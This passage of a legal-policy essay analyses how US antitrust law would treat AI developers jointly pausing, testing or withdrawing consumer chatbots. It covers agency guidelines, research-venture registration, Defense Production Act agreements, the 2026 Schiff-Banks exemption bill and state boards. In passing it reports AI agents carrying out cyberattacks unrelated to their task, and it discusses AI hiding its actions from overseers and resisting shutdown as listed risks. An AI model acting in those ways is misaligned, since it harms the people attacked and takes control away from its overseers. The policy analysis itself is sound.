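Until December 2024, firms could also consult guidelines without filing anything. The guidelines, which the two agencies issued in 2000, explained how the agencies would judge collaborations among competitors and described "safety zones" in which they would presume a project lawful. One zone covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 percent of each market affected. Another covered joint research if at least three independent rivals were able and willing to do similar research.

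In the invented market, only D and the outsider, with a combined 15 percent share, could have used the first zone. If all five firms do comparable research, any two could have used the research zone, because three others would remain. A, B, C and D together could have used neither, since they hold 95 percent of the market and leave only one rival. The zones did not cover agreements that are illegal per se, so even D and the outsider could not have relied on them for an agreement to stop selling assistants.

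ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* lists the four reasons the agencies gave for withdrawing the guidelines. The guidelines did not reflect later court decisions. They relied partly on policy statements that the agencies had since dropped, and so risked creating safe harbors with no basis in the antitrust statutes. Their methods of analysis were out of date, and they did not address new technologies such as AI. Two commissioners dissented, Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, who warned that businesses would be left "grasping in the dark".

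On February 23, 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC asked the public what new guidance on competitor collaborations should cover (DLA Piper, *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines*, 2026). They later extended the comment deadline from April 24 to May 21 (Justice Department, *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment*, 2026).

Several commenters raised AI safety. In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, Abbott (2026), the FTC's general counsel from 2018 to 2021, asked the agencies to say that they would ordinarily not challenge joint work on AI research, infrastructure, standards and safety testing, or privacy tools. He would also let companies coordinate on ways to stop models from producing dangerous content. But he would not protect "naked agreements on price, output, wages, or customer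 allocation", and the model agreement is a naked agreement on output.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information* asked for a safe harbor for work on both AI safety and AI security. It argued that the cybersecurity policy statement the agencies issued in 2014 and have kept is too narrow, because it deals with technical data such as IP addresses and the signatures of known attacks. AI developers also want to warn one another about prompts that defeat a model's safeguards or about deliberately corrupted training data.

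The International Center for Law & Economics wanted the 20 percent safety zone restored, with a 25 percent limit for joint research and a two-year grace period for collaborations that grow past either limit. It would still exclude agreements that are illegal per se. In the hypothetical market, the higher limit would cover one more pair, C and the outsider.

These groups generally favor lighter regulation, and their comments are less independent than they look because the Competitive Enterprise Institute quotes Abbott and Felstead, and the International Center for Law & Economics takes one of its main examples from Felstead. It is more significant that even the strongest supporters of safe harbors did not ask for one that would cover competitors who agree to stop selling a product.

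In July 2026 the agencies were still revising the guidelines, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Neither agency appears to have issued new ones by early December.

Felstead proposes that new guidelines include an express safe harbor for joint AI safety research, or at least state that the agencies will judge it under the rule of reason. A short joint statement like the one on cybersecurity would also do. He concedes that neither would stop private plaintiffs from suing or bind a new administration. Most of the Chamber's experts preferred guidance to an exemption, one of them because agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can fix a statute. That flexibility would suit researchers who want to test models together this year, but not the four developers, who would be giving up $19 billion a year in reliance on a document that the next officials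 could withdraw.

### Registering a research venture

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers longer-lasting protection because it is a statute and binds courts as well as agencies. Congress passed the first version in 1984, when supporters argued that the fear of lawsuits was holding back American technology. Congress extended the law to joint production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004.

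The act requires courts to judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason, whether or not its members have filed anything. If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. The notice must name the members and describe the venture's aims. In the earlier example, notification would cut a $9 billion judgment to $3 billion. It would not stop anyone from suing or from asking a judge to end the venture.

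Congress defined a joint venture broadly enough to include experimenting, testing models and exchanging research information. Felstead thinks two developers could probably use the act to design joint red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, or to exchange benchmarks.

He also notes that the rule-of-reason clause protects people who are "making or performing a contract", so it may not protect researchers at rival companies who simply swap findings. *Just Security* concludes that notification will generally not be available, because formal contracts are often unsuitable for such fast-moving work. This seems too pessimistic for a planned exercise, such as testing each other's next models, since two companies can write a short contract. The objection is stronger for the quick warnings that researchers exchange when something goes wrong.

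The model agreement fails for the simpler reason that a promise not to offer consumer assistants plainly restricts what the members provide. Congress excluded any agreement "restricting, requiring, or otherwise involving the marketing, distribution, or provision" of a member's products, with a few exceptions for what the venture itself creates. It also excluded agreements that allocate a market between competitors.

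Adding a joint laboratory would not solve this. If the four firms registered the materials laboratory described earlier, the act would cover its research but not the clause that closes every member's assistant. It probably would not cover the clause against selling a competing materials system either. The clause that keeps the laboratory's models out of chatbots is the most likely to be covered, because members may agree on how to license the patents and trade secrets that their venture develops.

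The exclusions also pose a problem for a pacing agreement. Felstead reads them as covering a pause in development and would have Congress amend them. Another exclusion applies more directly, because members generally may not restrict one another's separate research except to protect confidential information. A promise by A and B to stop training their own models would be such a restriction.

### Standards bodies

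The 2004 amendment gives standards organizations the same two protections when they develop a voluntary standard or test products against it. To qualify, an organization must be open, balance the interests involved, follow fair procedures, allow appeals and work by consensus. These conditions guard against packed votes like the one in the electrical conduit case.

But the amendment protects only the standards organization, and its definition of one expressly excludes the companies that take part. If A, B, C and D wrote a test for manipulative chatbots through such a body, subscribers could still seek treble damages from all four. Felstead suggests further study of whether the common auditor in a pausing scheme could qualify as a standards organization. An auditor hired by four competitors would have trouble showing openness and a balance of interests, and even if it qualified, the protection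 would not extend to its clients.

The model agreement could not qualify as a voluntary standard in any case, because each company decides for itself whether to follow a voluntary standard, and A would leave the market only if C had to leave as well. One of the Chamber's experts thought a standards organization might deal effectively with AI safety under current law. That is plausible for shared tests.

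### Agreements that the president sponsors

Only one existing route, section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, could in principle protect the model agreement from subscribers' lawsuits. The act gives the president powers over industry for national defense, and section 708 lets companies agree to cooperate at the government's request. The first version gave companies immunity for anything they did at the president's request under such an agreement (White & Case 2020). Congress later replaced this with a narrower defense.

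Under the U.S. Code's *Voluntary agreements and plans of action for preparedness programs*, the president must begin the process by finding conditions that "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". The president can delegate this task only to Senate-confirmed officials, who need the attorney general's approval before they consult companies.

Officials then chair the meetings at which companies work out the agreement. They announce each meeting at least seven days ahead, keep a full transcript, and include the Justice Department and the FTC. The sponsoring official must certify that the agreement is necessary, and the attorney general must find in writing that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose. An approved agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it. The model agreement has the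 same term.

In return, companies get a defense against civil and criminal cases under both federal and state antitrust law. They have to prove that they followed the rules and stayed within the agreement, and that the government actively supervised it. They lose the defense if the plaintiff shows that they acted in order to violate the antitrust laws.

In August 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency completed an agreement of this kind for the pandemic, which let manufacturers and distributors coordinate supplies of protective equipment, drugs and other medical goods. More recently, the Justice Department approved agreements sponsored by the Energy Department that let companies cooperate to secure enough nuclear fuel capacity, from uranium mining to reprocessing, to keep America's reactors running. The Justice Department leads the monitoring, together with the FTC and the Energy Department.

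Both agreements were meant to increase supply, in keeping with the section's stated concern for expanding production capacity and supply, whereas the four AI firms want to supply less. They might argue that closing chatbots would free chips and engineers for military science. An attorney general could easily reply that the government could buy the computing power it needed or use other parts of the same act to put defense orders first. Officials worried about dangerous assistants would have to explain why a shared safety test was not enough.

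A pacing agreement would have a better claim to clearance under section 708. It would target models that help people build weapons or break into networks, and an official could more easily find a threat to national defense in those. Felstead mentions section 708 only as a subject for future work, so this possibility remains largely unexplored. The agreement would also need a president more sympathetic to slowing AI than Trump has been.

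Congress last extended the Defense Production Act through September 2026, according to the Institute for Law & AI. But the act's expiry clause exempts section 708, so the power to sponsor agreements should survive even if the rest lapses.

A president's signature on an agreement does not by itself give companies this protection. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised strong internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to review the auditors' reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It does not appear to have gone through the steps that section 708 requires, so it probably gives the signatories no antitrust defense. They may not need one, since each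 company promised to check its own work and none agreed to sell less.

### What developers already do without clearance

As far as is publicly known, several joint projects have gone ahead without any of this protection. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public. Felstead thinks the companies may have feared that working on unreleased models would attract regulators. That is possible, but each company also had a commercial reason not to give its closest rival access to its next product, and neither has said which reason mattered more.

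Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit for AI safety, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The forum funds independent safety research. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, and in February 2026 it published an update on their progress. Few details of how the sharing works are public.

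By April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the forum to catch Chinese competitors copying their models, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The copiers train their own systems on a model's answers, which is called adversarial distillation. The companies were unsure how much they could lawfully tell one another and wanted clearer rules, according to the International Center for Law & Economics, which cites Bloomberg's reporting. This is better evidence of legal doubt than AI executives' general complaints because it concerns a particular project. The doubt seems to have limited what the companies shared but not stopped them from sharing.

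When the three companies share a warning, each remains free to decide how to respond. If they agreed to cut off the same suspected customers, they would be much closer to a group boycott. The forum would not protect a joint withdrawal either, since antitrust law still applies to agreements that competitors make inside a nonprofit.

The table compares the routes for three projects. Its entries are estimates, and those for the model agreement extend lawyers' arguments about testing and pausing. None of these routes would bind the European Commission.

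| Route | Shared safety testing | Pacing agreement | Model agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department review letter | Good chance of clearance, but often slow | Doubtful; the department might decline to answer | Refusal very likely |
| FTC advisory opinion | Good chance of clearance, but often slow | Doubtful | Refusal very likely |
| New agency guidelines, if they appear | Commenters want a safe harbor | Probably outside it | Outside it |
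| Cooperative research act | Rule of reason with a contract; single damages after notification | Probably excluded | Excluded |
| Standards body | Protects the body but not its members | Little use, since a voluntary standard binds no one to pause | No use |
| Section 708 agreement | Possible, though probably more trouble than it is worth | Possible if the president sponsors it | Possible on paper, but very hard to justify |

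## Proposed antitrust exemptions for AI safety

Existing laws would do little for the model agreement, so A, B, C and D could ask Congress for a new one. During 2026, AI executives, legislators and lawyers argued over several possible antitrust exemptions. Supporters wanted companies to be free to warn one another about dangers or to slow down together. None proposed to exempt an agreement to close a product, but one clause of the main bill is broad enough that it might cover a withdrawal.

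### The waiver Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. AI was speeding up the work of building the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently carried out cyberattacks that had nothing to do with their task. He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check whether it kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on how fast AI advances. Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

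Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, so antitrust law matters mainly for the joint standards and limits. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and "will require government support".

It is less clear how broad an exemption Amodei wanted. Stan reports that he asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations and thought government mediation would help. But AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a "broad exemption" that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The companies may have wanted more than Amodei did, or people on different sides may be describing the same request as "narrow" and "broad". A waiver only for conversations would let the companies discuss a slowdown but leave them open to a lawsuit once they agreed on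 one.

Neither version would protect a withdrawal agreement. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean "halting model training or technical progress". In November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. All five concern how companies build their strongest models. A, B, C and D could close all their assistants without slowing that work, and might even speed it up by moving the spare chips and engineers into research.

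### A law about cyberattacks

Supporters of an exemption usually point to the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to tell competitors about cyber threats because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies issued a policy statement on the issue that April, and Congress passed the act 20 months later.

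Under the act, companies do not violate antitrust law when, for a cybersecurity purpose, they exchange information about cyber threats and defenses or help one another deal with an attack. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that this exemption may have changed little about what was lawful but made companies far more certain of their legal position.

The act does not permit price fixing, market allocation, monopolization or boycotts, or let companies exchange prices, costs, customer lists or plans for future competition. A bank can therefore tell a rival which computers are attacking it, but the two banks cannot agree to stop offering online accounts until the attacks end. An agreement among AI developers not to offer consumer assistants would be much closer to the banks' agreement.

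The act was also temporary. It lapsed when its original term ended in September 2025, and Congress then revived it for months at a time. The sponsors of the AI bill still described it as current law in July 2026. A company relying on it should check that the latest extension has not run out.

### From the defense bill to a bill of its own

In June 2026 Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, proposed adding an antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators also secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year, before further negotiations. No such exemption appears to have become law by early December.

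On July 23, Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Latta and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, introduced it in the House. The Senate version went to the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's bill-tracking page *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026).

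The bill has two parts. One follows the 2015 act and would let companies share information and assistance about AI security risks. The other goes much further and would let companies "coordinate or enter into agreements" to reduce those risks by "delaying or otherwise limiting" the release, deployment, use, development or training of AI. Before doing so, they would have to send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction.

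Both parts cover the same six risks:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, copies or weaponizes AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone build or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.
- People lose much of their ability to oversee an AI system or shut it down.
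- AI improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers.
- Someone gains unauthorized access to AI, either for one of those four countries or in a way that creates one of these dangers.

Companies would have to prove that they more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk, meaning that no more than an insubstantial part of their conduct served any other purpose. Companies that proved this would be protected from antitrust claims by subscribers as well as by federal agencies. The bill uses the 2015 act's definition of antitrust law, which includes state antitrust laws to the extent that they are consistent with federal ones.

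The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) calls the bill a "narrowly tailored antitrust safe harbor". That description fits the part on sharing information, but the sponsors loosened the terms for joint delays between June and July. Latta's June version protected exchanges of information for coordinating a delay, while the July bill protects the agreement itself. Under Latta's version, companies would also have had to notify the FTC, and either agency could have removed the protection by finding that the companies were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". Under the July bill, once companies have proved their purpose, the attorney general can stop them only by showing that their conduct would probably increase AI security risks overall, so harm to customers would not be enough.

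### Whether the bill would cover a withdrawal

*The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), the sponsors' one-page summary of the bill from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, lists price fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolization as conduct that "stays illegal". But in the bill itself, that list limits only the part about sharing information, not the part about joint delays.

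The omission may be deliberate, since a joint delay can look a lot like a cartel. Adding the list would not settle the matter for the model agreement, because the list does not include output restrictions. Courts often treat an output restriction as a form of price fixing, but the four developers could respond with O'Keefe's point that firms cannot charge for a product they do not sell.

The phrase "otherwise limiting" the deployment or use of AI could easily include shutting down an assistant. The bill sets no maximum length for an agreement, so it would not rule out a five-year term, and it does not require any assistant to fail a test. However, the developers would need to tie the withdrawal to a risk listed in the bill, and the list does not include fraud, emotional dependence or bad medical advice.

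One of two arguments the four developers could try is that closing accounts to the public would make it harder for other labs to copy their models. Senator Adam Schiff's office notes that Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. But the four would still sell to scientists and engineers, and a determined lab could pose as one of them.

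The other argument is that an AI with a good model of people would be better at hiding its actions from its overseers, as Kumar and Garrabrant thought. This is close to the fourth risk on the list. But their essay also implies that the developers could close every chatbot and still train their systems on text that people wrote.

Proving an exclusive purpose would be harder still. C would have to show that it did not agree to the withdrawal partly to help its search engine, which might gain from it. If any executive told parents that closing the assistants would protect their children, the plaintiffs could use the statement as evidence of a purpose that is not on the list. Each company that claims the exemption has to prove its own purpose, so A, B and D might succeed where C failed. C could then be the only defendant left to pay the subscribers, and in the earlier example it would owe the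 whole $9 billion.

The developers would probably lose, but they would at least get a trial about their purpose, which they would not get today under the per se rule. The next table compares the proposals. Its entries are estimates where a proposal's wording is ambiguous.

| Text | Sharing safety information | Agreeing to slow down | Agreeing to withdraw assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, 2015 | Covered for cyber threats | Not covered | Not covered |
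| Amodei's waiver | Covered for some conversations | Unclear | Not covered |
| Latta's amendment, June 2026 | Covered for six risks | Covers discussions, and perhaps agreements | Doubtful |
| Schiff and Banks's bill, July 2026 | Covered for six risks | Covered after notice to the Justice Department | Possible, if a listed risk is the only purpose |

### The case for an exemption

Supporters argue that without an exemption, a careful company loses customers to a careless one. *Just Security*'s article makes this argument in the most detail. It was written by self-described advocates who developed a similar proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors.

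Just Security suggests that releasing a new model only to trusted partners at first might delay the foreign labs that copy American models. But a lab needs access to only one good model. If three developers hold back similar models for 90 days and a fourth releases its model immediately, the lab does not have to wait, and the three developers lose three months of sales with no benefit to the country. An agreement among all four to wait would delay the copying, but a court might well treat it as an illegal output restriction.

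Another example is government testing. A recent executive order asked developers to give the government 30 days to review new models before release, and earlier reports had suggested 90. A company that alone volunteered the full 90 days would give its rivals a two-month lead.

This proposal also has better evidence than most that antitrust law is stopping useful work. Chris Meserole, the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that because of antitrust concerns its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify copying and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it." His members would benefit from an exemption, but he described a specific discussion that had not taken place. He also said that copying had helped shrink the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months.

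Unlike agency guidance, an exemption would protect companies from private plaintiffs and state-law claims. According to the paper, it would also help small developers, many of which are outside the forum and have fewer lawyers.

The bill has backing from across the political spectrum. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists the Future of Life Institute, the America First Policy Institute and Google among its supporters. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said that once companies could coordinate without legal risk, they would "lose the excuse for staying silent". In its statement, Google praised shared threat intelligence, standards and benchmarks but did not mention joint delays, so its support is weak evidence that it wants to slow down with its rivals.

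The argument that restraint benefits less careful developers also applies to withdrawing from the consumer assistant market. An antitrust exemption for the four developers would not entirely solve this problem, because the developer outside the agreement could still take their customers, and the safety benefit would shrink as that developer grew.

### Why officials and experts object

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of the companies' requests. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he argued regulation would make it harder for new companies to challenge the existing ones, and that adding an antitrust exemption should worry people more. He said this was his personal opinion and that President Trump would set policy. The "moat-digging" remark, which the Law360 headline attributes to the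 Trump administration, also accuses the companies of wanting protection from competitors.

Two Republican senators went further on the same day as Ferguson. *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026) reproduces a Politico report in which Josh Hawley of Missouri answered "Absolutely not" and asked whether companies wanted an exemption so they could "collude together". Ted Cruz of Texas accused the executives of trying to "lock in our monopoly status" and said that a company about to destroy the world should simply stop. Cruz was speaking at a hearing of the Judiciary Committee, which has the Schiff and Banks bill.

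Cruz's last point is fair when applied to a company that believes its own product is that dangerous, but it does not address the supporters' argument that the other companies would carry on.

In an August post, before he asked for the waiver, Amodei replied to the charge of seeking protection. He said that the proposals Anthropic supports are meant to slow the leading companies and help smaller ones, according to Fortune (2026). In the same post, archived by the newsletter The Code, he pointed out that the California safety law Anthropic backed exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. He wanted pacing to apply to the very best models without limiting developers who were catching up.

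This is a reasonable answer about small challengers, but less so about the leaders. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should police itself. He observes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. If the leading companies negotiated a slowdown among themselves, it could leave Anthropic in front.

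Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse. They object to the exemption more than to cooperation itself, and they propose a way to structure safety talks "until real leadership arrives in Washington".

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its antitrust experts in November whether safety cooperation needs an exemption or guidance, or whether existing law is enough. It quoted seven answers, only one of which left room for an exemption. One expert said that antitrust law has long disfavored exemptions and that AI developers had shown they lack the incentive to keep AI safe, so government should regulate them in advance. Another accepted that fear of lawsuits might prevent useful cooperation but saw "little reason to clutter the law with bespoke exceptions". A third doubted that Congress would write anything coherent. The expert who was open to an exemption feared a "slippery slope"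 if companies coordinated without clear rules.

Seven anonymous answers to a business lobby's question are a small sample, but they matter because these experts did not share Ferguson's suspicion of safety regulation. Some rejected an exemption even though they thought AI safety was a serious problem or wanted cooperation to continue.

The accusation that AI developers are trying to shut out competitors is less plausible when they agree to withdraw from a market than when they agree to slow down. Four companies that give up $19 billion a year in consumer assistant sales are not defending their position in that market. The accusation would become plausible again if they tried to stop others from taking their place.

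### What an exemption for the model agreement would need

An exemption for the model agreement would need stricter terms than the July bill's, because the agreement would take away a product people already use. The terms in this table are suggestions.

| Term | Objection it answers | Closest provision in the July bill |
|---|---|---|
| It covers only general-purpose assistants sold to the public, including any inside a search engine | The firms could close other products, or C could gain by moving users to its search engine | Companies define the restriction in their notice |
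| It names the danger and the evidence that would end the withdrawal | The agreement bans safe assistants along with unsafe ones | Companies must name a risk, but nothing ends the restriction |
| Officials approve the agreement first and supervise it | Private companies should not decide what the public may buy | Notice only |
| It expires after two years unless officials renew it | Exemptions outlast their reasons | No expiry date |
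| The firms publish the agreement and the officials publish their reasons | Secret deals hide other motives | The notices stay confidential |
| The firms may not discuss prices, customers or their other products | Safety meetings turn into a cartel | Applies only to sharing information |
| The firms may not deny the outsider or newcomers their models, chips or investment | The exemption is a moat | None |
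| Subscribers get six months' notice and copies of their data | Customers bear the cost | None |
| Only the government may punish a firm that returns early | Rivals should not police one another | None |

The first term would be hard to write. Unlike the model agreement, it would let the accountant keep her spreadsheet assistant at work, but employees could then use office assistants for personal conversations. Officials would have to either shut down harmless products or allow some of these conversations.

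The Justice Department's lawyers could judge whether the firms were discussing prices, but they would need help from an agency that tests AI, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to judge whether chatbots were making AI harder to control. Under the July bill, by contrast, no official would have to make either judgment before the companies began. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers a stricter model, since officials must attend the meetings and approve the agreement.

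The rule against blocking newcomers would protect the public's remaining choice but could defeat the agreement's purpose. A reasonable compromise would be to end the exemption once companies outside the agreement served, say, 30 million people. If the outsider doubled its subscriptions every year, as in the earlier example, it would pass that number in the fourth year. A could then return to the market, but a new leader would have 40 million subscribers, so A might refuse to sign on those terms.

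Congress would also have to decide how much protection to give. It could remove all liability, or limit subscribers to recovering their actual losses, as it does for registered research ventures. The second option would leave subscribers with a remedy if the developers abused the exemption, but few boards would accept the risk of a $3 billion judgment for conduct that officials had approved.

An American exemption would not bind the European Commission, and Europe's top antitrust official argued in September that competition between AI companies reduces risk, according to Law360. The four developers would therefore have to limit the withdrawal to the United States, or leave Europe out of the agreement and let each company decide alone whether to withdraw there.

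The last term in the table would change the agreement the most. If only the government could punish C for returning to the market, A would have to trust officials to enforce the agreement, and a later administration might not. But if officials chose the products, set the length of the withdrawal and enforced it, the arrangement would be much like an ordinary regulation, and Congress might ask why the companies needed an agreement at all.

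## Having government impose the restriction instead

Congress could forbid anyone to sell a consumer AI assistant in the United States. A, B, C and D would then close their assistants because the law required it, with no need for an agreement among them. The statute would also bind the outsider and any newcomer, which the model agreement cannot do. If C returned to the market early, the government would punish it.

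### Obeying a law is not a conspiracy

Firms do not form an agreement by obeying the same statute, so Section 1 does not apply to their compliance. The Supreme Court relied on this point in *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), in which landlords argued that the city's rent cap was price fixing. The Court held that a restraint government imposes on its own is not concerted action, even though everyone has to comply with it. It distinguished laws that let private firms choose the restraint and then give their choice legal force.

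Firms lose this protection when they agree on more than the law requires. Suppose Congress bans consumer assistants for people under 18 from January 1. The four firms may then close minors' accounts. But if they also agree to turn away 18- to 20-year-olds as a precaution, the statute does not protect that agreement. Nor would it protect a joint decision to close minors' accounts the previous July.

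A vague statute makes it easy for developers to create an antitrust problem by mistake. If Congress banned chatbots that "simulate friendship", developers might want to settle among themselves what the words mean, and that would be an agreement about which products to sell. Asking the regulator for a public ruling would be safer.

Encouragement from officials does not count as a legal requirement. In 1935 and 1936 the major oil companies in the Midwest bought up surplus gasoline to keep prices from falling, and they later argued that federal officials had known and approved. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court reinstated their convictions and said they would have had no immunity even if government employees had "winked at" the program. The Virginia lawyers in *Goldfarb* lost partly because no state law had required their minimum fees. If a president asked four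 developers to close their assistants and they agreed among themselves to do it, they would have no more immunity than the oil companies had.

### Asking for the law together

Rivals may lobby for such a statute together, even if they expect to profit from it. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), a group of railroads hired a public relations firm to turn voters and lawmakers against long-distance trucks. The firm put out material that seemed to come from independent civic groups, and the campaign helped persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill that would have let trucks carry heavier loads. The truckers sued and lost. The Supreme Court reasoned that Congress wrote the Sherman Act to regulate business, not politics, and that lawmakers need to hear what people want, including people with selfish motives.

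*United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) extended the rule to requests made to executive officials. Large coal companies and the miners' union had pressed the Secretary of Labor to set a minimum wage that smaller mines could not afford for companies selling coal to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer. The Court said that joint efforts to influence officials are lawful even when their purpose is to eliminate competition. But it added in a footnote that a trial judge may admit evidence of lobbying if it helps show the purpose of another agreement. In *Buist*, the companies' calls for federal rules therefore cannot be the violation, but the judge might still let a jury see them.

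The four developers could draft a bill to ban consumer assistants, share lobbyists and testify together. They should discuss only the bill at their meetings, because agreeing on what each would do if Congress refused to pass it would amount to the model agreement.

The cigarette industry once asked Congress for something similar to what the four AI developers want. In July 1969 Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, told a Senate subcommittee that the cigarette makers would stop advertising on television and radio if Congress protected their agreement from antitrust law. Congress instead banned the commercials, which ended in January 1971. The ban applied to every cigarette maker, so none needed an exemption. The result was mixed for public health, because broadcasters also stopped running most of the antismoking messages that federal rules had required alongside the commercials,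 and cigarette sales rose for several years. The companies gave up far less than the four AI developers would, because they kept selling cigarettes and saved the cost of the commercials.

The courts do not protect a sham campaign, in which firms use the government process itself to hurt a rival and do not care about the outcome. In *California Motor Transport v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972), large trucking companies had allegedly opposed their rivals' applications for operating licenses whether or not they had a case. Developers that objected to every license the outsider sought under a future AI law would risk losing protection. They also could not shut down their assistants for a month to force Congress to act, since the Washington trial lawyers' boycott was illegal even though it was meant to make a government act.

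*Allied Tube* sets another limit on *Noerr* protection. The steel companies that packed the association's meeting argued that they were petitioning government, because many states and cities copy the association's electrical code into law. The Court disagreed because the association was private, its members had money at stake, and no official had given it authority. The jury awarded the plastic-conduit maker damages for sales it lost because buyers followed the code on their own, but not for sales it lost because governments adopted the code. AI developers could likewise owe damages for the market effect of a private standard that ruled out every consumer assistant, even if they published it hoping that states would enact it. If they took the same text directly to a legislature, *Noerr* would protect them.

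The protection also covers lobbying that succeeds for improper reasons. In *City of Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising* (1991), a billboard company with more than 95 percent of its local market had close ties to the city's leaders, who passed an ordinance that made it hard for a newcomer to put up billboards. The Supreme Court refused to make an exception to this protection for cases where officials conspire with the firms they favor, though voters may still remove those officials and prosecutors may charge them under bribery laws.

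### A state board run by the industry

A state can also displace competition. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not restrain a state acting as a sovereign. If a state legislature itself banned consumer assistants, the ban would be exempt from antitrust law without meeting any further conditions. The exemption is harder to get when the state leaves the decision to people in the industry.

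The test for those cases comes from *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980). California required wine producers to set resale prices, and the state charged a wholesaler, Midcal, with selling Gallo wine below the set price. The Supreme Court held that such a scheme escapes antitrust law only if the state has clearly expressed a policy of limiting competition and actively supervises how private firms carry it out. California had a clear policy, but its scheme failed the test because the state neither set the prices nor checked whether they were reasonable.

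*North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) applied the supervision requirement to a state agency. Six of the board's eight members were practicing dentists elected by other dentists. After dentists complained about cheap teeth whitening in shopping malls and salons, the board sent at least 47 letters telling people without dental licenses to stop offering it. The Court held that when people active in a market control the board that regulates it, the state must supervise the board. The supervisor must not be active in the market, must have the power to veto or change decisions, and must actually review their substance, not just have the authority to do so.

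Suppose a state creates a seven-member Consumer AI Board, with one executive each from A, B, C and D and three members of the public. The board votes four to three to ban consumer assistants in the state, where 10 million of the country's 100 million subscribers live. A statute that only directs the board to "promote safe AI" probably does not express a clear policy, because the Court has held that a general grant of power does not imply permission to suppress competition. A statute that let the board "prohibit the sale of general-purpose assistants to the public" should be clear enough.

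The board would still fail the supervision requirement, which applies because executives of the four firms hold a majority of its seats. A rule that each order takes effect after 30 days unless the attorney general objects would not fix this if the attorney general's staff filed the ban without reading it. The Supreme Court rejected a similar arrangement for setting title insurance rates in *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance* (1992). The attorney general would have to study the case for the ban and approve it personally, or the governor could replace two of the executives with independent experts so that the industry no longer controlled the board. Otherwise the FTC could treat the board's vote as an agreement among four competitors to withdraw their assistants.

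A state's ban would apply only within that state, so the firms could go on serving the other 90 million subscribers. A state may be able to ban the assistants even though they are sold across state lines. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from the offspring of tightly penned sows, although nearly all of that pork came from other states.

### When a European government requires it

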